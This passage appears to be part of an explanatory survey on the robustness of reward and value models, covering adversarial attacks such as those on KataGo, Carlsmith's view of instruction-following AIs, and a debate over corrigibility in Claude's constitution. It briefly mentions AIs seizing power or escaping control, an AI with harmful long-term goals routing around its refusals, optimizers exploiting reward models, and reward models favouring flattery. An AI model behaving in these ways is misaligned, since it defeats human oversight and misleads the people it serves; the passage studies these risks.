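Experiments with discrete inputs show some limits of these ideas. Separate checks can make the same error, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge of their reward models. KataGo kept losing to variants of attacks it had learned to beat, so repeated resets might lead to a long series of new attacks before they produce a reliable overseer.

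*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It defined "solve" only as making sure that nobody could exploit a system in practice to cause a catastrophe. It cites cryptography as a reason for some hope, since people kept breaking new ciphers for a long time, but the standard adopted in 2001 is still believed to be secure in practice.

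They also consider the objection to their own view that many errors do little harm. Suppose the reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block when the road signs have certain stickers on them, and −10 for a crash. An attacker could waste the passenger's time but couldn't make crashing score higher than arriving. Similarly, a text reward model that overrates long answers is a nuisance, but one that overlooks a wrong drug dose could get someone killed.

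### Values that are good enough for ordinary use

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values could lead to a world with almost nothing of value in it, but denies that developers have to build AIs that optimize their own long-term goals so hard. Developers could instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse any opportunity to seize power or escape control. Such an AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, but its judgment can be strange on other inputs. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though they fail on adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person.

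The essay *reasons not to trust ai* takes the same failures as a warning that AIs may have "alien concepts", which would make a test such as the bar exam weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a person. Carlsmith partly agrees, in that he thinks people will find it harder to predict how an AI with strange motives will behave in a new situation. He also acknowledges that an AI with harmful long-term goals might look for a way to pursue them that its refusals don't cover.

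Of these positions, Carlsmith's is the most sensitive to the type of input, because it depends on which inputs an AI will encounter. If outsiders can send a value model only text, they can't use the quick and nearly invisible attacks that work on pixels, and the remaining failures may be acceptably rare in ordinary use. Restricting inputs to text helps much less if an optimizer chooses them, since it will keep producing whatever scores well.

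*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies the dispute to current language models. It discusses the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, including when they should defer to people. The author is impressed by how well these models understand human values in ordinary language, but doubts that if a future Claude searched hard for improvements that seem good to it, they would also seem good to people. The author therefore wants Claude to defer to humans more than the document requires.

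The author also gives two arguments against this view. First, human preferences may not withstand a powerful search either, in which case the search itself would be the problem, whether a human or a model does the judging. Second, training on preference ratings from an AI can work better than training on human ratings, which would be hard to explain if the AI's standard for a good answer matched the human one only superficially.

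A simple model shows how an AI could judge better than the people it learned from. Suppose morality consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each person has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, independently of everyone else. The average person then gets 90 right, and only about one in 38,000 gets them all right. The majority of a large group would almost certainly get every question right, so a model that learned the majority's answers would do better than nearly everyone in the group.

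Adding more raters helps only if people make different mistakes. If most raters prefer flattering answers, adding more of them won't correct the error. A value model that rewards flattery has then learned its training data correctly, and making it more robust to pixel changes or word swaps would only make it reward flattery more consistently.
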